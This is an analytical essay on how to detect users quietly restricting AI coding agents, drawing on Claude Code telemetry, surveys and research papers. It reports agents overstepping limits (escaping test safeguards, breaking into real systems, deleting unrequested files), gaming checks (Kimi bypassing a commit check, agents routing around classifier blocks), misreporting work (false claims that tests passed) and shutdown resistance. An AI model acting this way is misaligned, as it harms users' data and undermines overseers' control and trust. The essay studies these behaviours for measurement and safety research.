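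The banks imposed the restrictions after experimental OpenAI models escaped the safeguards of a test and gained access to systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and other organisations. Several banks then set up internal teams to examine their own systems. Reuters attributes the restrictions to those events, not to misbehaviour by the banks' own agents. The restrictions therefore look like precautions, and they show how news about one model can lead people to restrict another that has behaved well.

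The banks' restrictions aren't silent de-scoping in the strict sense, because the banks had no unwanted action by their own agents to report. Still, the public learned of the restrictions through unnamed sources, although the banks may well have discussed them with regulators or suppliers. If large banks can limit their agents with so little publicity, a small company that does so after a real mistake is unlikely to attract any. One source also said that the Hugging Face incident had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models. A decision not to adopt a model leaves even less evidence, because there are no old permissions to compare with new ones.

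### Meanwhile, programmers are loosening their settings

The best data on permissions come from Claude Code, whose users are, on average, granting the agent more permissions over time. Anthropic reported in August that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that start programs and manage files. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

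Nearly all of these users had written broad rules. About 5% of active users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because these programs can run almost any code. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

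These figures come from settings files and sessions, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or on the definition of an incident. They are hard to reconcile with a widespread pullback from agents. But Anthropic published them to show that people were tiring of permission prompts and that automated review would be safer, so it counted the users who had loosened their settings. It gave no number for deny rules, deleted allow rules or returns to manual approval.

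A rising average can hide many people who cut back. Take an invented group of 1,000 active users, of whom 445 have an allow rule, and suppose that the following happens over five weeks:

- 85 users write their first allow rule.
- 30 users delete theirs after the agent does something unwanted.
- 10 users who had an allow rule stop using the agent altogether.
- 20 users keep their allow rule but add a deny rule for the action that upset them.

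At the end, 490 of the 990 remaining users (49.5%) have an allow rule. The share has risen by five points, as in Anthropic's data, even though 60 people, 6% of the original group, restricted or abandoned the agent. The share would also have reached 49.5% if 50 of the original 1,000 users had added an allow rule and nobody had cut back.

The 10 who quit are the hardest to see, because a percentage of *active* users excludes them. The 20 who added a deny rule don't change that percentage. Someone can reasonably let an agent run tests without asking and also forbid it to delete anything, so a settings file may be looser in some ways and tighter in others than it was a month earlier.

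The other two measures have similar problems. The 62% includes anyone who has ever bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again", even a user who tried it once, regretted it and went back to manual approval. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a programmer who opens 30 sessions a day counts 30 times as much as one who opens a single session and watches it closely.

Someone who loosens a setting doesn't necessarily trust the agent. Users approve nearly every individual permission request but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they apparently object when the question seems worth reading. Habit may also matter, and Anthropic has separately studied how people's use of auto-approval changes with experience.

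### How common is silent de-scoping?

The share of users or companies that silently de-scope an agent in a given period is

*P*(*U*) × *P*(*D* | *U*) × *P*(*S* | *U*, *D*)

where *U* means that the agent did something unwanted and the user noticed, *D* means that the user restricted it because of that, and *S* means that they told nobody who could record or study what happened.

There is rough evidence about *U* for large companies. Between about a third and nine-tenths report some kind of trouble, depending heavily on the question. The 53% and 65% figures for agents that exceeded their limits deserve the most weight, although both come from surveys whose sponsors sell protection against such agents.

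The evidence about *D* is weaker. The nearest substitutes are Sinch's figure for rollbacks and the 40% of IBM's respondents who changed a policy, but both include many responses that leave an agent's permissions unchanged. There is no figure for *S*. If 65% of companies had seen overreach and 40% of those had restricted an agent because of it, 26% would have de-scoped one. The silent share could then be anything from zero to 26%, though the 65% and 40% come from different surveys that asked about different things.

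For individual users, even the first two factors are missing, because the survey by Salerno and colleagues didn't separate precautions from responses to something an agent did. It is reasonable to believe that companies often withdraw an agent at least once, and that some people tighten permissions, although the average user loosens them. Any percentage for silent de-scoping itself would still be a guess.

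## When is a restriction evidence of misalignment?

Even an exact count of restrictions would not show how many agents misbehaved. People restrict an agent because it overreached, but also because it worked badly or cost too much, because their employer changed the rules, or because they saw news about somebody else's agent.

### Rival explanations

| Cause of the restriction | What would point to it |
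|---|---|
| Overreach | The user had just interrupted or undone something they never asked for, and the restriction covers that kind of action |
| Capability failure | The user had just undone a failed attempt at what they did ask for, and may have switched to another model |
| Cost | The change follows a bill or a usage limit, and affects expensive features whether or not they are risky |
| Company policy | Many users get the same change on the same day, through an administrator's settings |
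| Security practice | The limit was there before the agent's first task, or arrived with a scheduled review |
| Change of task | The permission belonged to a finished project, and the user restores it when similar work comes up |
| News about other people's agents | Restrictions rise at unrelated companies after a publicised incident, with nothing unusual in their own logs |

These causes can combine. A user might ignore a small overreach at first, then restrict the agent because of it a month later, after reading that an agent deleted someone's database.

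Plain caution probably accounts for many restrictions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a simulation with 113 US adults who don't work in the software industry. Before their AI assistant had a chance to misbehave, 35 of them wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for another 16, so 93% of the rules restricted the assistant.

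Product changes can look like restrictions too. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores it when the user leaves auto mode. A user who merely accepted the new default has therefore lost such a rule without objecting to anything. Until August 2026, Anthropic charged subscribers for the extra processing by auto mode's classifier, so someone who went back to manual approval may just have been saving money. The American banks that cut their agents' access in November were reacting to OpenAI's models, not their own.

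Capability failures are the hardest to distinguish from overreach, because either can lead a user to undo the agent's work and then restrict it. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real coding sessions and used an AI model to find where developers objected to what the agent had done. They call all 16,118 of these episodes misalignment, so their use of the term includes ordinary bugs.

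| What went wrong | Share of episodes (some count more than once) |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| It botched a command | 2.9% |

The log didn't show the cause in 27% of the episodes, and in nearly half of those involving faulty code. The logs also omit problems that developers fixed themselves without comment. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide minor bugs more often than overreach, which developers tend to complain about. Even so, among overreach cases where the log showed how the problem ended, developers had taken over the work in 13%, the highest share for any type of problem, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining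 to an agent what to reverse.

### What a restriction is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a user noticed overreach, given that they restricted the agent:

*P*(*O* | *R*) = *P*(*R* | *O*) *P*(*O*) / (*P*(*R* | *O*) *P*(*O*) + *P*(*R* | not *O*) *P*(not *O*))

Here *O* means that the user noticed overreach during the month, and *R* that they restricted the agent. The following numbers are invented.

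| | Users | Share who restrict the agent | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed overreach | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Did not | 9,800 | 3% | 294 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 374 |

The probability that a user who restricts an agent has noticed overreach is 80/374, or about 21%. That is roughly 11 times the 2% rate among all users, but nearly four in five restrictions still come from users who noticed no overreach.

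If 5% of the 200 report what happened, there will be 10 reports. The restrictions include 80 real cases, but an investigator would have to review 374 restrictions to find them.

The answer depends heavily on the 3%. Suppose a news story triples it to 9% for a month while the agents behave exactly as before. Restrictions rise from 374 to 962, and the probability that a given restriction reflects overreach falls to 8%. The increase in restrictions would not mean that the agents were getting worse.

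A narrower count gives better evidence. Suppose the investigator counts only restrictions that a user makes within an hour of interrupting the agent or undoing one of its actions. If 30% of the 200 users who noticed overreach do this, and 0.3% of the others, the count includes 60 restrictions from the first group and about 29 from the second. The probability that a counted restriction came from a user who noticed overreach then rises to about 67%. The narrow count misses 140 of the 200 cases, but the broad count already missed 120, so on these numbers the higher probability is worth missing 20 more.

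The 0.3% may be too optimistic, however. The one-hour limit filters out most restrictions prompted by policy changes and news stories, but not those prompted by capability failures, since people also undo faulty code. If another 40 users restricted the agent soon after undoing a bug, the probability would fall to 46%. A recorded reason for the interruption would help to distinguish capability failures from misalignment.

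### From overreach to misalignment

Confirmed overreach by an agent does not by itself show misalignment, because misalignment is a tendency of the model, while overreach also depends on the product around the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested agents on 500 harmless tasks that offered some opportunity to go too far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with the permission checks off. The same model overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing. A user who restricts only one of these products is therefore reacting largely to the product.

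In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They call it a mistake if the system doesn't know that it will cause such harm. They interpret "knowingly" very broadly, to include, for example, an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned and harm that a model doesn't try to hide.

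*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the same distinction to users' intent and explains why it matters in practice. If a confused model deletes something important, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to delete it will find a way round the filter. The post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have harmless explanations, but they were chosen to make this point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless.

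When a user's deny rule blocks an agent, what the agent does next may be better evidence about its alignment than the restriction itself. An agent that stops or asks for help was probably confused, while one that uses a different command to get the forbidden result has ignored a clear sign of what the user wants. Some alternative approaches are legitimate, though, so an investigator would have to check whether the agent got the result the user had refused to allow.

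#### Why "could have known" is a better standard than "knew"

A transcript rarely contains an admission. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, put ten models through 35 simulated workplace scenarios, each combining a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, with an opportunity to misbehave. They then checked each model's written reasoning for four things:

1. awareness of the threat
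2. awareness of the opportunity
3. recognition that taking it would be wrong
4. an explicit justification for taking it or not.

If a misbehaving model's reasoning contains all four, they argue, its values have failed. If some are missing, the model may lack the capability to understand the situation, or its written reasoning may not reflect what drove the action. Google's Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but showed all four in only 30%. So in at least about a quarter of its runs, it misbehaved without showing all four in its written reasoning. An investigator who required explicit knowledge would excuse those runs.

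A model's own account can also be misleading in the other direction. During security tests, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems over the internet after prompts had told them that they had no internet access. In July 2026 Anthropic described the events as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. It later decided that it had relied too much on those statements. When its researchers showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of one of the models, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Editing the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real made little difference to that model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

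Anthropic now calls the behaviour misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness. This definition is broader than the company's earlier one, which referred to an agent with its own goal, because these models never pursued anything beyond the exercise.

To support a finding of misalignment, a transcript should show that the agent knew or could have known what the user intended. "Could have known" can mean that the relevant information was in the agent's context and that a fresh copy of the same model, when asked, draws the right conclusion from it. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

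#### Three test cases

Cases with ambiguous instructions are the most disputed. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user casually asks Claude Code to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one has an outdated-looking name but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code deleted all five. The request didn't mention the passwords, so the transcript can't show that the agent knew the user wanted them. It could have known if it had opened the file first. If it never looked, it was careless, and the case for misalignment is weaker.

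Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. In Claude Code with the Chinese model GLM-4.6, the overreach rate was 17.1% without the paragraph and zero with it. The effect shrank to 2.6 points in the larger benchmark, where they also varied other features of the tasks. People rarely list everything an agent mustn't touch, so a model that regularly misses obvious unstated limits still tends to act against what users intend, even if it follows stated ones. The fresh-copy test would help here, because if the model can name the limit when asked, it could have identified it during the task.

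Researchers have similarly disagreed about models that disable a mechanism meant to shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, also found that the clarity of the instruction mattered, but the models differed substantially in how much they resisted. If a clearer prompt stops one model from resisting in one setting, that can rule out misalignment as the explanation there, but not for the other models.

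An ignored instruction is usually stronger evidence of misalignment. Tang and colleagues describe agents that marked tasks as done although the developer had told them to wait for explicit approval. The agents carried on after repeated objections, each of which put the developer's intent into the transcript again. The main exception is an instruction that has dropped out of the agent's working context, as Summer Yue's did, because the model then has no way of knowing about it.

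In a harder example from the Alignment Forum post, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a file. The library was already full of errors that the check would catch, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated the prompt by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". It bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors. When the researchers described the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors alone.

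They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, partly because Kimi never tried to hide the shortcut from a reviewer. They added that they could easily be wrong. The verdict seems lenient, because Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require concealment and Kimi's third-person answers suggest it could tell what the user wanted. By the "could have known" standard, Kimi's shortcut looks like a mild case of misalignment.

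In a clumsy error, by contrast, the transcript shows the right plan and the wrong command. For example, an agent might mean to delete a temporary folder, as the user asked, but mistype the path and delete another one. Running the task again would help confirm the diagnosis. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates models' errors into a systematic part and an incoherent part. If twenty repeats produce different slips, the agent is clumsy. If it deletes the same wrong folder every time, it might have a harmful tendency, or it might lack the same piece of knowledge each time.

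An investigator can't run any of these tests with a settings file alone. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace incidents to the system's design, to the context (including unclear requests) and to errors in the agent's handling of the task. To tell these causes apart, they recommend that developers keep the prompts, the model's reasoning and actions, and details of the system and the tools it used. Rerunning an episode also requires a snapshot of the files as they were at the time. Even with all these records, one episode can't establish a tendency, so the investigator also needs to find the same behaviour in other sessions or reproduce it in tests.

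### Misbehaviour that nobody notices

The invented example counted only users who noticed overreach. An agent that deletes a file nobody misses will keep all its permissions.

Anthropic has tested how well people notice dangerous commands before the commands run. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

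The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "yes", but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The decline over a session could partly reflect who reaches 50 prompts, since people who approve everything go faster and are more likely to get that far. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

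The company also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the automated check. The two groups of users may differ in other ways, but people evidently approve some serious overreach.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. The 34 who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, but they had only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and a short list of familiar errands to compare them with. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have welcomed the phone call, and overreach that pleases the user won't lead to a restriction either.

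Even after restricting an agent, a user may miss its next overreach. The participants who wrote their own rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them.

These detection rates could greatly change the invented example. If 59.6% of affected users noticed the overreach, the 200 who noticed imply about 336 cases, and the 80 restrictions account for 24% of them. If 13.6% noticed, there were about 1,470 cases, and the restrictions account for 5%. Neither rate transfers directly, because both studies measured whether people refused an action beforehand, and a user who approves a deletion may still notice the missing file the next day.

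Some kinds of misbehaviour are also easier to notice than others. A deleted folder is obvious, but if an agent wrongly claims that its tests passed and the user believes it, the user sees nothing to undo. Tang and colleagues found that such false claims made up a growing share of developers' complaints and faulty code a shrinking share, and that counts only the claims somebody caught. The agent needn't be hiding anything on purpose. Investigators found no attempted cover-up in either the Kimi tests or Anthropic's incidents. But the Alignment Forum post warns that a competent misaligned model would probably misbehave where it had a plausible excuse, and a user who accepted the excuse would have little reason to restrict it.

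Restrictions are a better signal of crude, visible failures than of concealed ones, so they can fall even when behaviour does not improve. Suppose a model produces 100 crude overreaches and 100 concealed ones, users notice 60% of the crude and 5% of the concealed, and 40% of those who notice restrict the agent. That gives 24 restrictions for crude overreach and two for concealed. If the next model produces 50 crude overreaches and 150 concealed ones, restrictions fall from 26 to 15, although the total number of overreaches is still 200.

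## What could usage data from agent products show?

Restrictions can be treated as evidence about an agent only if someone records them. The table lists nine things a user might do after an unwanted action, and what an employer would learn about each from Claude Code's telemetry export. The export uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a company's software-monitoring system.

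| What the user does | What the export contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an action | A rejection, labelled as a "No" or a dismissed prompt | The reason and, by default, the command |
| Interrupts the agent | No event of its own | The interruption itself |
| Adds a deny rule | Later rejections, if the rule blocks something | The new rule, and which rule caused each rejection |
| Returns to manual approval | The old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger | The reason |
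| Revokes a credential | Logins and logouts for Claude Code only | Any change at another service |
| Disconnects a service | The disconnection | By default, the service's name |
| Undoes a change | Nothing, if the user does it by hand | The whole event |
| Gives the agent shorter tasks | Running times and counts of actions | Whether the tasks changed, and why |
| Abandons the agent | The last session | Whether the user quit, changed jobs or went on holiday |

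Going by Anthropic's documentation, the export records looser permissions better than tighter ones. When a user clicks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule and logs the choice under a separate label. It logs nothing when a user writes a deny rule. So an employer could get the impression that a team's permissions were steadily loosening, even if the team was adding as many deny rules as allow rules.

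Rejections are also easy to misread. When a personal deny rule blocks an action in an interactive terminal session, Claude Code logs only the catch-all label "config". When a script runs Claude Code unattended, the same rule is logged as "user_reject", as if someone had answered "No". One old rule in a nightly script could generate thousands of apparent refusals. Versions before 2.1.216 also put that label on some technical failures, so recorded refusals may fall after an update even if users behave the same way.

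Returns to manual approval are recorded best, because the log distinguishes a key press from some of the changes the product makes itself. But the documentation describes the event that logs these returns only for mode changes, so a user who edits a settings file to start later sessions in manual approval may never trigger it.

An employer could find some of the agent's changes that were later undone. If an optional setting is on, the export includes the identifier of each commit (a saved set of changes) the agent makes, and the employer could search the project's history for later commits that reverse them. This search wouldn't have found the unwanted edits in the invented example, because the engineer discarded them before committing anything.

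Shorter tasks are the hardest to interpret. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a post on the vendor blog jellyfishresearch, analysed companies' exported Claude Code telemetry and found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. If that company sped up its tests, the agent's runs would get shorter without anyone trusting it less. The post also acknowledges that its data can't distinguish a person interrupting the agent from a person giving it more context.

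Salerno and colleagues cite interviews that identified four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits in advance, planning together, watching the work live and reviewing it afterwards. Claude Code's export is most useful for live oversight but weak on the later review, when a user is likely to discover that an agent has edited the wrong project.

### Who receives the records

None of this export goes to Anthropic. Administrators can turn it on for the whole company and stop staff from redirecting it. Anthropic's Cowork, another agent product, exports the same kind of permission decision. OpenAI's Codex also logs decisions about the agent's tools, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes how Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, can export data to any compatible system.

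The most detailed records are therefore scattered across many employers, most of them too small to see a pattern. In the invented example used for Bayes' rule, 80 of 10,000 users noticed overreach and restricted an agent in a single month. At that rate, a company with 50 programmers would have one such case every two and a half months.

The maker can see far more users, but in less detail. As of May 2026, Anthropic's own telemetry was on by default for customers who used its API directly and off by default for those who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anyone could turn it off.

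Anthropic has nevertheless published figures for approvals, interruptions and the types of allow rule in users' settings files, and it could presumably count deny rules in the same way. A deny rule often contains a file path, which Anthropic's telemetry leaves out, but a count by type of action wouldn't need the path. The export to employers can already do something similar for rules that administrators set, reducing a rule against reading a particular file to the word "Read" and blanking out the rest.

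Outsiders have to rely on what developers make public. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* suggests using settings files in public code repositories to compare projects that give agents high autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. The idea is sensible, but the files contain little to compare. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files and found explicit permissions in only 31 of them, about 0.5%. About 58% of the files had exactly one commit, so they can't show whether a restriction was added later. After a bad surprise, a user would normally put a deny rule in their personal settings, which usually stay on their own machine.

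Public session transcripts are more promising. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from developers who agreed to share them, and grew from 205 repositories in April to 707 in September. The 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied came partly from an early version of that dataset and partly from chat histories that developers saved in public repositories. Because the sessions have dates, a researcher could check whether a developer gives an agent smaller tasks after objecting to something it did. But the average repository has only about 13 sessions, and when they stop, the researcher can't tell whether the developer abandoned the agent or just stopped publishing the logs.

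### What Anthropic learned from its own data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of how users' supervision of an agent changes with experience. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it analysed actions from the API individually.

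Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, and it means interruptions can rise without any increase in unwanted actions. Users who have turned off approval prompts can't reject a bad command by answering "No", so they have to interrupt the agent.

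Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason.

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

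The five categories Anthropic published add up to 68%. None is specific to overreach, which could be among the corrections, the "excessive" cases or the unpublished 32%. Some people who wanted to deploy the code themselves may have been keeping a risky action away from the agent, and others may simply have preferred to do it.

Other researchers classify user messages differently. *SWE-chat* counts a message as a correction if the user "provides missing information or redirects the approach". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) separates corrections, rejections, interruptions and changes of direction, and doesn't count a message as pushback if it adds information that the agent could not have had. Much of Anthropic's largest category could therefore count as pushback in one dataset and not in the other. The narrower definition in *SWE-WhatIf* is better for studying de-scoping, since a user who supplies a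 missing detail isn't complaining about the agent.

The study is also limited to one company's models. Claude classified the conversations, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check its work. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

The biggest limit for studying de-scoping is that Anthropic had "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions. About 80% of the actions it sampled from the API seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether a safeguard was original or added later. If a company takes a database tool away from its agent after a bad session, Anthropic might receive requests that no longer include the tool, but it couldn't reliably find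 the session that led to the change.

Even for Claude Code, an apparent sign of lower trust can have another explanation. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then got somewhat shorter. Users might have been giving the agent less freedom. Anthropic suggests instead that the number of users had doubled, which brought in more varied work, and that people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at their jobs. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

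### How departures could produce the same curve

The rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% could mean that individual users grew more trusting, or that cautious users were more likely to leave. The numbers here are invented.

| | First session | Session 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who auto-approve | 200 | 100 |
| Users who don't | 800 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share who auto-approve | 20% | 40% |

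No user in this example ever changes a setting. Half of the users who auto-approve leave before session 750, as do 81% of those who don't auto-approve. If many of the 650 cautious users left because the agent did something they hadn't asked for, the curve would reflect a loss of trust rather than growing trust.

Anthropic's chart covers all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic doesn't say that the same people appear at both ends, and they probably don't. Someone who joined on the first day would have needed about five sessions every day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the study. So the right-hand end of the curve covers only very heavy users, while the left-hand end also includes people who tried the product a few times.

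A simple check would be to plot the auto-approval rate from the first session onward for only the users who reached 750 sessions. In the invented example, 100 of those 250 users auto-approved from their first session, so the line would be flat at 40%. If the line for real users rises, at least some of them became more permissive. Anthropic could also publish how many users in each mode stop using the product, which would show directly whether cautious users are more likely to leave.

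Some of the real increase probably comes from people loosening their settings, because manual approval was the default and everyone who used auto-approval must have turned it on at some point. But the published curve can't show how much of the increase this explains.

### Following users after a harmful session

A better study would start with sessions that went badly and look at what the users did next. Anthropic already has a way to find such sessions. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them from 0 to 10 on two scales. One scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured the severity of the harm, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

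The earlier comparison of manual approval (6.3% of flagged sessions) with auto mode (2.4%) came from this grading and counted unrequested actions with a severity score of at least 7. Anthropic did not report whether the users restricted the agent afterwards.

To find out, researchers could match each harmful session with a similar one that the safety systems hadn't flagged, from a different user. They would then count how many people in each group restricted the agent over the next two weeks. Suppose there are 2,000 sessions in each group, all from different users:

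| | Users | Restricted the agent within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| After a session with unrequested harm | 2,000 | 180 (9%) |
| After a matched session | 2,000 | 60 (3%) |
| Difference | | 120 (6 points) |

If the matching is good, about 120 of the 180 restrictions happened because of the harm, and the other 60 would have happened anyway.

Matching on the kind of task matters most, because someone who works on a live database is more likely to lose data to an agent and may also be more likely to tighten permissions for unrelated reasons. The sessions should also have the same permission mode, because a user who already approves everything manually can't switch to manual approval. Matching on experience, session length and model would help too. The researchers could also check how often each group restricted its agents in the two weeks before the sessions. If the users who later suffered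 harm were already doing so more often, the groups weren't well matched.

The maker could then look up how many of the 180 had sent it feedback or opened a support ticket. If 12 had, users would have made at least 108 of the 120 extra restrictions, or 90%, without telling the maker. That would give the first real figure for the silence factor. The maker still wouldn't know whether those users had told their employers or posted about the incident.

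The result would apply only to serious harm that an automated system can recognise. A few unwanted edits to a README would probably not be in the sample. If the safety systems missed harm in some of the matched sessions, the comparison would underestimate the effect of harm on restrictions. A small difference wouldn't mean that users were content, because many might never have noticed the damage.

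### Comparing users on different models

A maker may also want to know whether a new model leads more people to restrict the agent than the old one did. Comparing the month before a release with the month after won't answer this, since a news story or a price change could affect everybody at the same time. The solution is to keep some users on the old model. In another invented example:

| | Restricted the agent in the month before | In the month after | Change |
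|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the new model | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 points |
| Kept on the old model | 3.0% | 3.4% | +0.4 points |

The restriction rate also rose by 0.4 points in the second month among users who stayed on the old model, so the new model probably didn't cause that much of the increase. That leaves an effect of 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 points, or 1,100 extra restrictions for every 100,000 users who moved to the new model. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

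The maker should choose at random who gets the new model. If users choose for themselves, those who switch may be more adventurous and give the agent riskier work. The groups also need to be large. With 10,000 users in each, the margin of error on the 1.1 points would be about 0.7 points either way, treating the four rates as independent samples. With 1,000 in each it would be about 2.3 points, and the maker couldn't rule out that the new model had no effect.

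Even a clear effect would not show that the new model was more misaligned, since restrictions have many other causes. Counting only restrictions that come soon after an interruption or an undone action, as in the Bayes example, would exclude some of those with other causes. The maker would then have to read or grade a sample of the sessions to find out what had gone wrong.

People may also give a more capable model more to do. If users on the new model let it take 50% more actions each month, their 4.5% restriction rate equals the original 3.0% in restrictions per action. Both rates would be useful, since the rate per user shows how many people lost confidence and the rate per action is closer to a measure of how the model behaves.

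### When the default changes

Either study could give wrong results if the product changed during the study, and Claude Code changed considerably in 2026. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Enterprise and API customers were due to get the same change later. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

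The change removes most of users' chances to refuse something. If 1,000 users each see 50 permission prompts a week and refuse 3% of them, they make 1,500 refusals a week. If a new default eliminates 90% of the prompts and users refuse the same share of the rest, refusals will fall to 150, though the agent may be attempting the same things as before.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar automated review. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, but the agent often responds to a block by finding another way instead of asking the user. Only about 7% of chats with this review interrupt the user, so in most chats the user never gets a request they could refuse.

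In auto mode, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier repeatedly blocks the agent. The user didn't choose these switches to manual approval, so they shouldn't be counted as a loss of trust. They are still worth counting separately, because an agent that the classifier blocks three times in a row may well be overreaching.

The February curve for auto-approval can't simply be extended past August either. Before the change, users who auto-approved had usually chosen to, but afterwards many had only kept the default. Returning to manual approval now takes a deliberate step, so it is a better signal than it used to be.

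Because different plans were to switch at different times, researchers could compare plans that had changed with plans that hadn't, using the same method as for comparing two models. This would be weaker evidence than random assignment, because a company on an Enterprise plan differs from a hobbyist on Pro in many other ways.

Administrators' changes create a similar problem. Garner Health used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and a count of users would treat that one decision as 550 changes. A company that banned auto mode after a single bad incident would distort the count in the other direction. Claude Code's export to employers includes an event for changes to centrally managed settings, so an analyst with access to it could count such a change once.

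### Consent and privacy

Anthropic graded only the flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. People who refuse may well have more sensitive work, and so more to lose from an agent's mistake. If they are also quicker to restrict the agent, a study of those who consented will underestimate how often people restrict agents.

How long the company keeps the text of a session also matters. Under the policy in force in May 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Code data for five years if a consumer allowed its use to improve models and for 30 days otherwise. It kept business customers' data for 30 days by default, and some Enterprise customers could arrange for no retention. If a user tolerates an overreach and restricts the agent six weeks later, the company may have a record of the restriction but not of what caused it.

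The maker can follow people from a bad session to a later restriction only if it can link sessions to the same user. Anthropic evidently can, since it has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. But that sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, which would be far too few for this purpose. A study of restrictions would need the full histories of a smaller number of users, which is more intrusive.

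Employers' logs raise their own privacy problems. For staff who sign in with a Claude account, each event includes an email address unless the employer filters it out. A log meant to show how the agent behaves could also show which employees interrupt it most. Employees who knew this might hesitate to press "No".

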